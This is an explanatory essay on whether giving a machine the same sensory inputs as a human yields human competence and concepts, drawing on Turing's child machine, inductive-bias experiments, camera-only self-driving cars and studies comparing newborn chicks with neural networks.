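# Does giving an AI the same inputs as a human give it human competence and human concepts?

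## What is the argument, and what would "the same inputs" mean?

The sufficiency claim is that giving a machine the same sensory inputs as a human is enough to produce human-level or humanlike results. It appears in computer vision, robotics, linguistics and artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, often only in passing. The argument is that people learn to see, drive and speak from light, sound and touch, so a machine that receives the same inputs should be able to learn the same things. Some people extend this argument from skills to concepts, and then to values.

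Spelled out, the argument is short:

1. People reach competence X by learning from inputs I.
2. Engineers can give a machine I.
3. So the machine will reach X.

Competence means how well a system does a task, whatever method it uses. (The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, follows the linguists and uses the word for underlying knowledge instead.)

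The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because what is learned depends on the learner as well as the inputs. We can write this as result(learner, inputs). The human case establishes that result(human, I) = X, which proves that I carries enough information for some learner. The sufficiency claim is that result(machine, I) = X. Inferring the second from the first requires an extra premise, either that every reasonably powerful learner extracts X from I or that this particular machine resembles a person in the relevant respects.

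The human case is still a counterexample to the claim that a stream of images could never contain enough information to recognise a face, since sighted people learn to recognise faces from what they see. But newborns may already have knowledge of the world from evolution, in which case their success shows only that the inputs I plus that knowledge are enough. A learner that starts with nothing might need more than I.

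Animal cases show that human inputs do not give every learner human competence. Firestone recounts the case of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom human parents raised among human children and taught American Sign Language as they would a young human signer. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with matched experience, and never acquired the syntax. The philosopher Clark Glymour gives the example of his six-year-old daughter and her pet frog. The frog's behaviour suggests that its world contains roughly two categories, a brown spot in the water and a fast large motion nearby. These cases show that the argument needs some account of how the machine resembles a person, though they do not show that a machine will fail.

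### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought easier than programming an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be simple and most of the machine's abilities would come from its education. He described equipping a machine with "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. The alternative was to start with an abstract activity like chess, and he wanted people to try both.

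*Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes Turing's 1948 plan for a machine with television cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. Turing said this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but gave it up as too slow and impracticable. He instead tried teaching a much simpler machine with "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and was disappointed with the results.

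Turing, though, thought the same inputs were neither enough nor strictly required. He listed three contributors to an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. The initial state is not an input, and he expected experimenters to try one child machine after another, much as evolution does but faster, because the first would be poor. He also thought a machine could be taught without having all the human senses. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow.

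His real bet was that the initial state could be small. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, argued instead that what a child learns rests on innate mental structure, such as a readiness to interpret sensations as coming from objects that continue to exist when nobody is looking. In slides with the same title, he called the blank starting point the "Lockean baby", after the philosopher John Locke, and bet that it would need a long time just to infer that there are three-dimensional objects.

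People now make the argument in three forms. The first is that people drive mainly by sight, so a car with cameras should need no other kind of sensor. The second is that children learn to see and talk from what passes in front of them, so a model trained on video from a child's point of view should learn what the child learns. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tests this second form and opens with Turing's child-machine passage. The third is that people absorb values by living among other people, so a machine trained on records of what people say and do should absorb human values.

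### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Suppose a machine trains on 1,000 labelled pictures, 500 of cats and 500 of elephants. Every cat-shaped thing has fur, and every elephant-shaped thing has grey wrinkled skin, so the rules "go by shape" and "go by texture" both label all 1,000 correctly. If the machine is then shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the shape rule gives "cat" and the texture rule gives "elephant", and the training pictures provide no evidence about which is right.

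More pictures of the same sort would not help, even a million of them. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes this exact:

P(shape rule | data) / P(texture rule | data) = [P(data | shape rule) / P(data | texture rule)] × [P(shape rule) / P(texture rule)]

Both rules predict every label perfectly, so the first ratio on the right equals 1, and the learner ends with the same odds it started with. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another when both fit its data equally well. In a neural network, which does not store a list of rules and their probabilities, this bias may be only that some features are easier to compute than others.

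Hermann and Lampinen (2020) observed roughly this in *What shapes feature representations?*. They made pictures in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly, and then measured how well they could recover each feature from the trained network. One feature was always much easier to recover than the other, and it was the one that had been easier to recover before training. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. In some other tests, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. So adding a few conflict pictures to the thousand might not be enough for the network to learn the shape rule. If ten of them showed cats in elephant skin with the label "cat", the texture rule would still score 99%, and a learner that picks up texture easily might well not go on to learn shape.

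Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, ran the two-rule example on people and a network. Both learned to sort artificial figures, built from coloured patches, into five categories. The overall shape identified the category, and so did a second feature, which was the position of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure, depending on the version. Twenty-five people did each version. In the first three, people went by shape. When the figures kept the second feature but lost their shape, people scored between 20% and 24%, where guessing gives 20%. The network did well on those same figures, and when the two features conflicted, it mostly followed the second. In the whole-figure colour version, 12 people went by shape and 13 by colour, so it may be misleading to speak of a single human bias.

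But as Malhotra and colleagues point out, these adults had spent decades in a world where shape is a good guide, and a network had not. A learner can acquire a bias from earlier data. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), an untrained network matched new objects by shape 35% of the time, by colour 33% and by texture 32%; after training, it was far more sensitive to changes in shape than in colour. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore ask for a fairer test, in which the machine gets a human's whole lifetime of inputs and not just the last thousand pictures.

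This is a good reply, but the same problem arises earlier in learning. The earliest experiences also fit more than one rule, so something the learner did not learn has to determine which rule it adopts. Learners also differ in how strongly they keep a bias once they have it. Malhotra and colleagues took a network whose earlier training had taught it to favour shape, froze 49 of its 50 layers, and taught it the new categories. The network switched to the other feature once that feature became the more reliable guide. People in the first three versions kept using shape even when it worked for only 80% of the training figures and the other feature worked for all of them.

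### What else shapes a learner

A network's architecture is how many units it has, which connect to which, and what each can compute. It affects which rules the network learns easily, but among present-day networks it sometimes matters less than one would guess. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 models trained on the same image collection and found that the class of architecture had no significant effect on how widely a model's ways of grouping objects recurred in other models. Brains are full of feedback connections, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) concluded that feedback might not be necessary for a visual reasoning task that others thought required it. Still, these are all artificial networks, and differences among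 them are a poor measure of how far any of them is from a brain.

The training objective is what training adjusts a model to do better, such as labelling images correctly or predicting the next frame. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) isolated its effect with a version of the two-rule example from grammar. English speakers turn "My walrus does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliary verbs like this, a learner could move the first one or the one that belongs to the main clause. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on 50,000 pairs of statements and questions in which both rules gave the same result, along with sentences to copy. They then tested the networks on sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces nonsense. Under every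 objective, the networks scored close to 100% on familiar kinds of question. On the new kind, networks trained to predict every next word chose the correct verb about 75% of the time, and no other objective did consistently well across five such tasks. The 75% is an average over five runs, some of which reached 100%, so the random starting point also affected the result.

Inherited structure is whatever a learner has before its first experience. Hardly anyone denies that animals have some. Even B. F. Skinner, the psychologist famous for explaining behaviour by reward and punishment, took built-in behaviours such as suckling and babbling for granted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*). The dispute is over how much structure there is and how specific it is. Linguists have debated this through the "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which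 Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out in steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*: the sentences children hear are compatible with several grammars, children reliably arrive at the right one anyway, so children must have biases specific to language. The last step goes too far, because the first two show that a learner needs some bias but leave open whether that bias is specific to language.

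Experiments on this question have given mixed results. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained two types of network to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech that children had heard, then used them to score six ways of forming a question. The top-scoring option depended purely on sentence structure only 26% or 27% of the time, whereas children reliably get this right. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 million words of more varied text beat chance on four classic puzzles of English grammar, but improved less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. By contrast, *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) reports humanlike preferences in learners with no innate bias specific to language.

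The mix of sentences in the training data may partly explain why next-word prediction worked for Ahuja's networks and failed for Yedetore's. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks trained on many sentences with one clause inside another learned the structural rule, those trained on simpler sentences learned a rule based on which word comes first, and mixtures gave unstable results. Sentences in speech to children average about five words. So the content of the inputs can reduce how much bias a network needs to learn the structural rule, which supports the case for matching the inputs closely.

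The order of experience matters too. A child sees a few faces and rooms over and over before seeing much else, while engineers usually shuffle a network's training data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that learning order is one of several factors that bias what a network represents.

A baby also partly controls her own inputs through her body, since turning her head changes what she sees next. Video from a camera on her head records the changing view but not her decision to turn, so a model trained on it sees only the results of someone else's choices. Turing seems to have sensed this difficulty. Proudfoot reports that Turing doubted a machine without a body could easily learn languages, since this seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion.

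People tend to forget the readout, the procedure that turns a model's internal representation (the pattern of activity by which it encodes an input) into an answer to a particular task. Earlier tests with conflict pictures had found that a common type of network relies on texture. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) changed the pictures and the procedure to follow the way psychologists test children, and a wide range of networks then favoured shape. Ahuja and colleagues studied a single network that, early in training, picked the correct verb for 30% of the new sentences. By switching off some of its components, they obtained one smaller network that was always right and another that always made the error the first-auxiliary rule predicts. The question of which rule the original network had learned may have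 no answer until someone specifies a readout.

### Which match, and how close?

Two systems can match in competence but differ in strategy, meaning the features and steps they rely on to reach their answers. The shape rule and the texture rule, for example, both score 1,000 out of 1,000 but use different features. Systems can also differ in their concepts, the ways of grouping things that they use to judge and act on new cases. The shape rule would label a bronze statue of a cat "cat." A person would probably call it a statue of a cat, an answer neither rule can give. Even if everything else matched, systems could differ in their values, meaning what they aim at or treat as worth protecting. Con artists, for example, understand trust as well as honest people do but use it to deceive.

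The three modern arguments require different items on this list. A passenger wants a self-driving car to be competent and may not care about its strategy, at least until the car meets a road where two strategies would make it drive differently. Anyone who hopes that a machine will learn human values needs its concepts and values to match those of humans, and a high test score is weak evidence that either does.

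"The same inputs" also comes in degrees. At its loosest, it means the same kind of sensor, since a camera takes in light as an eye does. It can also mean the same scenes, such as the kitchens, toys and faces that a child sees. At its strictest, it means the same stream, moment by moment. The head-camera video that Lin and colleagues use is among the best available, with 863 hours from 31 children between 6 and 30 months old. At twelve waking hours a day, that is about ten weeks of one child's life, and because the video is pooled from many children, no single child experienced all of it. Even with a perfect recording, the sensors would differ. Firestone notes that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edge. A digital image may be equally sharp all over, so a person and a machine looking at the same photograph may be processing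 different images.

How closely a machine's inputs match a human's affects what a result shows. If a machine fails with loosely matched inputs, a defender of the sufficiency claim can always ask for a closer match, but if it succeeds, the task evidently didn't require the finer details of human input. Camera-only cars test the claim with the loosest kind of match, and they need to match only human competence, not human concepts.

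## Do camera-only cars show that human senses are enough for driving?

Most companies that build self-driving cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras to see the road and defends the choice with a version of the sufficiency claim.

In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller describes the April 2019 presentation at which Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, told the audience that they had driven there using vision and their own neural nets. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said. He added that people design roads, signs and traffic lights for human eyes, so a camera can record the information a driver needs. He also called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress. Musk objected to detailed maps, saying that a car that needs one will fail when the road changes.

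The remark about lasers shows only that some learner can drive by sight, which is weaker than the claim that human senses are enough. Karpathy supplied a version of the missing premise when he argued that a sophisticated enough neural network could learn to drive from a large, varied collection of the odd things that happen on roads. By Miller's figures, Tesla had gathered over a billion miles of data by 2019, while Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, had about 10 million. Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers. So Tesla could concede that lidar helps and still prefer cameras, because cheaper cars bring in more data. That argument doesn't depend on any comparison with people.

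Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, replied in a talk reported in August 2026. He accepted that people can drive with just their eyes, "so there's that proof of existence", as TechRadar quoted him. According to Carscoops, he considered cameras reasonable for roughly matching human performance or for assisting a driver. But he wanted "strongly superhuman performance" from driverless cars, and said weak sensing makes their safety level off too early. He described reliability as a ladder of nines, in which going from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times as much work as the step before. He also described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar picked out a pedestrian the cameras could barely detect.

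### Do a driver and a car get the same inputs?

Tesla's supervised driving system uses eight cameras that together cover every direction, according to *Article 39*, the company's safety dossier for European regulators. The cameras are worse than a pair of eyes in some ways and better in others.

Human eyes can handle brightness from starlight to midday sun, a range of more than a billion to one, but they can need half an hour to adapt fully to the dark, and their range at any one moment is far smaller. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to cover a range of about a million to one in a single picture. Miller points out that eyes have special cells for dim light and that cameras struggle with pedestrians in dark clothes at night, though people struggle with them too.

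At the centre of gaze, a person with normal eyesight can separate details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, so a camera needs roughly 60 pixels per degree to be as sharp. A camera 3,000 pixels wide reaches this if it covers 50 degrees, but has only 25 pixels per degree if it covers 120. The eye is this sharp over only a degree or two, so a driver compensates by moving her eyes several times a second. She may therefore see a distant sign more sharply than the car's cameras do, but the cameras record a cyclist behind the car at the same moment.

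A driver can also lean forward to see past a parked van, and squint or lower the visor against the sun. A splash of mud on the windscreen hides little from her, because her eyes are well behind the glass and she can look around the mud. The same splash on a camera's cover can hide most of the picture.

Drivers use other senses besides vision. They hear sirens, and they feel a skid through the inner ear and the seat. Hearing can't be essential, since deaf people drive. "Camera-only" means "without radar or lidar", not "without any other sensors". Tesla's cars also have motion sensors, which do roughly the inner ear's job, and satellite positioning, which has no human equivalent.

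The largest mismatch between the car and a human driver is in their experience before they learn to drive. A sixteen-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 70,000 hours of experience, almost none of it driving. She already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. Tesla trains its network to imitate good human driving and has a huge supply to draw on. Owners have driven over 6.5 billion miles with the system on, which Tesla equates to more than 6,000 human lifetimes of driving. If the car succeeds, this extra driving may have made up for having much less experience of everything else.

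### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes from roughly the first eight months to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported an estimated 800,000 miles driven, or one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver.

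That comparison is probably unfair to Tesla, because its "minor collisions" are ones hard enough to nearly set off an airbag, while companies must also report some much gentler bumps to NHTSA.

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. By the end of September, its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without anyone supervising from inside, according to a Chinese report on Tesla's third-quarter results (Su Yang, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a critical newsletter, counts 24 crashes in NHTSA's reports on these cars, which would be roughly one per 80,000 miles. This is one commentator's tally, and it includes three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Earlier in the year, when Tesla had only 14 unsupervised cars on the road, Electrek saw limited good news in the latest NHTSA release, because the system was not causing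 serious crashes.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). We can't calculate a useful safety rate from this number without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how severe each crash was.

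Even 2 million miles without a crash would be weak evidence. If a car has no crashes of a given kind in *n* miles, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate of such crashes is about 3/*n*. For 2 million miles, that is one crash per 670,000 miles. According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or other single-use restraint, and puts the average driver's rate at one per 505,000 miles. So 2 million miles with no major collision would be just enough to show that the cars were better than average. Showing that they were ten times better would take about 15 million miles without one. Deaths are even rarer, at around 1.2 per 100 million miles on US roads, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were better than average.

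### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla has far more miles from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches and stays ready to take over. In early 2026 the company reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). Musk and other executives have said FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver.

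Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports Reuters' finding that, for its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for everyone else it counted all crashes, including minor ones. Reuters also found that Tesla had compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks newer safety features. Tesla's own account of its method describes a narrower baseline of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. This is closer to Tesla's airbag count, though a car can need a tow when no airbag has deployed. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and not a serious safety analysis.

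Tesla says the best comparison is with its own cars driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking turned on. In its European dossier, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than these cars, depending on the type of road. This comparison accounts for differences in the cars' ages, but Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for weather, time of day or traffic.

Those omissions could matter a lot. Suppose that people and FSD are equally safe, with one crash per million miles in clear weather and ten in fog, and that owners always switch FSD off in fog. If a tenth of manual driving is in fog, manual driving will have 1.9 crashes per million miles and FSD will have 1.0. FSD will appear to prevent 47% of crashes even though it prevents none. The real effect of owners' choices about when to use FSD may be much smaller, but the published figures can't rule out an effect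 this large.

The counts also depend on how recently the system must have been active before a crash. Tesla includes a crash if FSD was active within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, uses a 15-second window. If a driver notices trouble and takes control eight seconds before a crash, only NHTSA's window includes it.

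Reports to NHTSA show that serious crashes happen with the system on. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in the partly redacted federal records. These counts mix FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and do not show who or what caused each crash.

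All the supervised figures, good and bad, have a more basic problem as evidence that human senses are enough for driving. A person is watching the road too, so the figures measure how well the car and the person drive together.

### Waymo's record, and why it doesn't settle the matter

Waymo had driven some 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel by August 2026, about a hundred times as far as Tesla. A company slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) covers more than 170 million of those miles, up to December 2025. Waymo reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, depending on whether one counts crashes that deployed airbags, caused injuries or caused serious injuries.

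Waymo made these calculations itself, and not everyone agrees that they measure the right thing. In February 2026, Fortune quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip. But the reported gap is large and based on enough miles to take seriously.

Lidar and radar are not the only possible reasons for the gap between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also credits detailed maps, which the company's cars use as a kind of memory, and a separate safety system that checks every planned path and can block it. Waymo has years more driverless experience than Tesla. The two companies also serve different cities, and a robotaxi on quiet streets meets different hazards from one on a motorway. Human help differs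 too. Motorhead found five reports from Tesla in which a remote person was driving when the car crashed, and none from Waymo. Given these differences, a sceptic could expect Waymo to do better even without lidar.

Some failures have little to do with sensors. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether Waymo's software fix worked after its cars kept passing stopped school buses illegally. A stopped school bus is large and bright yellow, with flashing lights, and a car cannot determine from lidar that it must wait. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) records a petition to the agency alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. If the allegation is true, the likely fault is in how the car reads or applies the rule.

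### When the cameras can't see

The most direct evidence about cameras comes from an NHTSA investigation of crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions were impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

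Tesla told NHTSA that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. It also described gaps in its data that the agency thought could have led to under-reporting.

Nine crashes among three million cars is not many, and people crash in fog and glare too. NHTSA's concern is specifically that FSD keeps driving without detecting that its cameras can't see, or detects it too late to warn the driver. A dazzled human driver usually realises they can't see and slows down. Better software might fix this, since a washed-out picture is a clue that something is wrong. But a second kind of sensor would give the car an independent check. If radar detects a lorry and the cameras show an empty road, one of them must be wrong.

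Older crashes are harder to use as evidence against cameras. Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white lorries that their vision systems had failed to detect against a bright sky. But Tesla was still using radar as well as cameras at the time, and only began dropping radar in mid-2021. Adding a sensor doesn't help much if the software doesn't use its data or gives it too little weight.

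### Removing the sensors from one system

A fair test would compare versions of one driving system that differ only in their sensors. One version would use cameras, radar and lidar, another cameras and radar, and a third cameras alone. All three would have the same maps, computing power and training miles. Engineers would have to train each version separately. If they unplugged the lidar from a finished car, they would be testing how well it drives after losing a sensor its network had learned to depend on.

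They would then test every version in the same situations, first in simulation and then on the road with a safety driver, and report the results separately for clear days, darkness, glare and fog. An average over all conditions could hide differences between the versions, because most driving happens when cameras work well.

Waymo says it has done something like this. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when the company removed one or more during training (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Neither that article nor Waymo's accompanying post gives figures. Better visibility also doesn't necessarily reduce crashes, since a car with fewer sensors may already detect a pedestrian soon enough to stop.

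Tesla may have useful evidence from its 2021 switch to cameras alone. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked the company for tests from before and after the switch, and for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that radar helped, but it could refer to a handful of cases or to a general finding. Even a full set of results would cover only radar and wouldn't show how much lidar adds.

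A different experiment could separate failures of the cameras from failures of the software. Researchers could show experienced drivers the car's own camera video, stop it shortly before a hazard, and ask what they would do. If the drivers would have braked in time and the software did not, the video contained enough information and the software failed to use it. If neither would have braked, the cameras are more likely to be the problem. This would test the sufficiency claim more directly than any crash rate does, because the drivers and the software would see the same video.

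### Matching the average driver, or far exceeding one

The human example supports only the first of Dolgov's two goals. It gives no direct reason to expect a camera-only car to be ten times safer than a human driver.

The gap between these goals may be smaller than it looks, though, because the average driver's record includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A car could beat that average without seeing any better than they do. Suppose 90 of every 100 crashes come from causes like these and 10 from hazards that no eye could have spotted in time. A camera-only car that avoided all of the first kind and none of the second would be ten times safer than average, which is about the best that Waymo reports with lidar and radar. If the split were 60 and 40, it would be only two and a half times safer. Much of the disagreement between Tesla and Waymo is about how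 safe a camera-only car can be.

The ceiling also depends on how much delay passengers will accept. Miller notes that a car with lidar could maintain its speed in glare that would force a camera car to slow. A car that can't see far in fog can stay safe by slowing down or pulling over, as a careful person would, but only if it recognises that it can't see, and NHTSA doubts that FSD does.

Tesla's cars have so far driven too few driverless miles to show whether even the first goal can be met. For the second goal, Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine with senses that people lack can be much safer than the average driver, but it doesn't show how close to that level of safety a machine could get without those senses.

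## What happens when an animal and a machine are raised on the same sights?

Controlled rearing comes much closer to isolating the effect of sensory input than comparing crash rates, which also reflect every other difference between a self-driving car and a human driver. An experimenter chooses everything an animal sees from the start of its life, which nobody could do with a child, and then gives a machine the same sights and the same test.

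Chicks suit the method because they can walk and look after themselves on their first day. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent. The parent then becomes part of what they see.

### A chick with one object

Justin Wood, a researcher at Indiana University, published the main experiment in 2013, and *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each one into its own white box, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide, with a screen at each end. For a week, one screen at a time showed a single virtual object about 8 centimetres across, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The box contained food and water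 but no other objects or animals.

Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous thing they see early in life and try to stay near it. Wood used this attachment as the test. Once an hour during the second week, the chick's object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and a camera recorded where the chick spent its time. The chick's object appeared from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object had the same size and colour and always appeared from the viewpoint the chick had grown up with (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*). So on most trials, the unfamiliar object matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did.

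*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% from the familiar viewpoint and 69% from new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The chicks could recognise an object from new sides after seeing it from only one. Wood concluded at the time that the newborn brain comes with powerful machinery for recognising objects.

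### The digital twin

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, gave machines the same problem. They built a digital twin of the box, a copy in a video-game engine, and put a simulated chick with a camera in its head inside. The simulated chick walked to a random spot while watching the object, turned its head in all directions for nine and a half seconds, then walked to another spot. The camera recorded ten small images a second until there were 80,000 for each of the four conditions in which Wood had raised real chicks (two objects, each from two viewpoints).

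They used these images to train vision transformers, which are neural networks that cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. Vision transformers start without the built-in spatial assumptions of convolutional networks, an older design whose wiring groups neighbouring pixels.

The networks had no labels. Their training objective was to give similar codes to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, meaning three in a row, and different codes to images from other moments. A code is the network's representation of an image, as a list of numbers. The researchers chose 300 milliseconds because neurons fire for roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds after an image appears, which gives a brain time to link it with the next ones. For the image at time *t*, training reduces this quantity:

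loss(t) = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

Here s(t, k) is the similarity between the codes for images *t* and *k*, and τ is a constant, 0.5 in this study, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The top of the fraction covers the next two images. The sum at the bottom runs over every image *k* in the training batch except *t*, including those two.

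The network can't do well by giving every image the same code. Suppose a batch contains 100 other images. If all the codes were the same, the fraction would be 2/100 and the loss would be 3.9. If the network instead gave the next two images a similarity of 1 and the other 98 a similarity of 0, the fraction would be about 0.13 and the loss would fall to 2.0.

Training the network to represent consecutive images similarly helps it with new viewpoints. A turning object changes only slightly from one image to the next, so linking each pair of neighbouring images should also bring the representations of more distant views closer. The training objective is also an inductive bias, since it builds in the assumption that things seen close together in time belong together. Chicks seem to have a similar bias, so the network had more in common with them than its inputs. When the object chicks grow up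 with moves too fast or too jerkily, they don't learn to recognise it from new viewpoints.

After training each network, the researchers froze it and attached a readout, which learned from labelled images to tell the two objects apart using the network's codes. In the easier version, the readout trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, then classified images from the twelfth. Networks with three, six and nine layers all matched or beat the chicks, and performed about equally well. A single-layer network did worse. Performance rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of training images from zero to 1,250, 10,000 and 80,000, and the larger networks didn't need more images than the medium-sized ones.

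In the harder version, the readout trained on one viewpoint range of each object and then classified images from the other 11. The networks still performed about as well as the chicks.

The networks trained on 80,000 images, which would take a little over two hours to view at ten images a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate very roughly that a chick sees three million images in its first week. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations, so it isn't clear which learner was more efficient.

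The twin shows that the views available in the box contain enough information for a learner with no built-in knowledge of objects. Wood and his colleagues therefore revised their 2013 conclusion, and now argue that newborn brains have a general ability to learn from sequences of images. The revision is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that chicks learn this way, because a chick could inherit what the network had to learn.

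The 2024 study found that chicks and machines tended to do poorly on the same viewpoints. Every kind of network with the time-based objective, except the smallest transformer, matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical chick did. This is some evidence of a shared strategy, but some views of an object may be harder for any learner.

### Different sights, different wiring

A machine may not need to see what the chick saw to pass the chick's test. Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on head-camera video of adults going about their day. Some did better than networks trained in the virtual box and some did worse, mostly by modest margins. Lee and colleagues found that a network trained on a huge collection of labelled photographs beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points with the one-viewpoint readout.

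Architecture mattered more when the inputs were unusual. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with an ordinary virtual object learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of it did not. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports that transformers with the time-based objective also failed on line drawings, while convolutional networks with the same inputs and objective succeeded. The convolutional networks are therefore worse models of the chick, though an engineer might prefer them because they learned something the chicks couldn't.

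### Was the comparison fair?

The most serious objection to treating the machine as the chick's twin is that the machine's readout received labelled images of both objects, even in the harder version. Nobody told the chick which object was which, and it never saw the unfamiliar one before testing began.

The researchers defend the readout on the grounds that it leaves the network's codes unchanged, so it only measures information that is already there. Neuroscientists use the same method to measure what a group of neurons encodes. This is a fair point, but a labelled readout can score well even on an untrained network. In the 2024 study, a 34-layer convolutional network with random connections scored 76.1%, while the chicks scored 69% on new viewpoints. The improvement from training is a better measure, because the readout helps equally before and after. Training raised a four-layer convolutional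 network's score from 52.5%, close to guessing, to 77.2%, which is good evidence that it learned something useful from the box.

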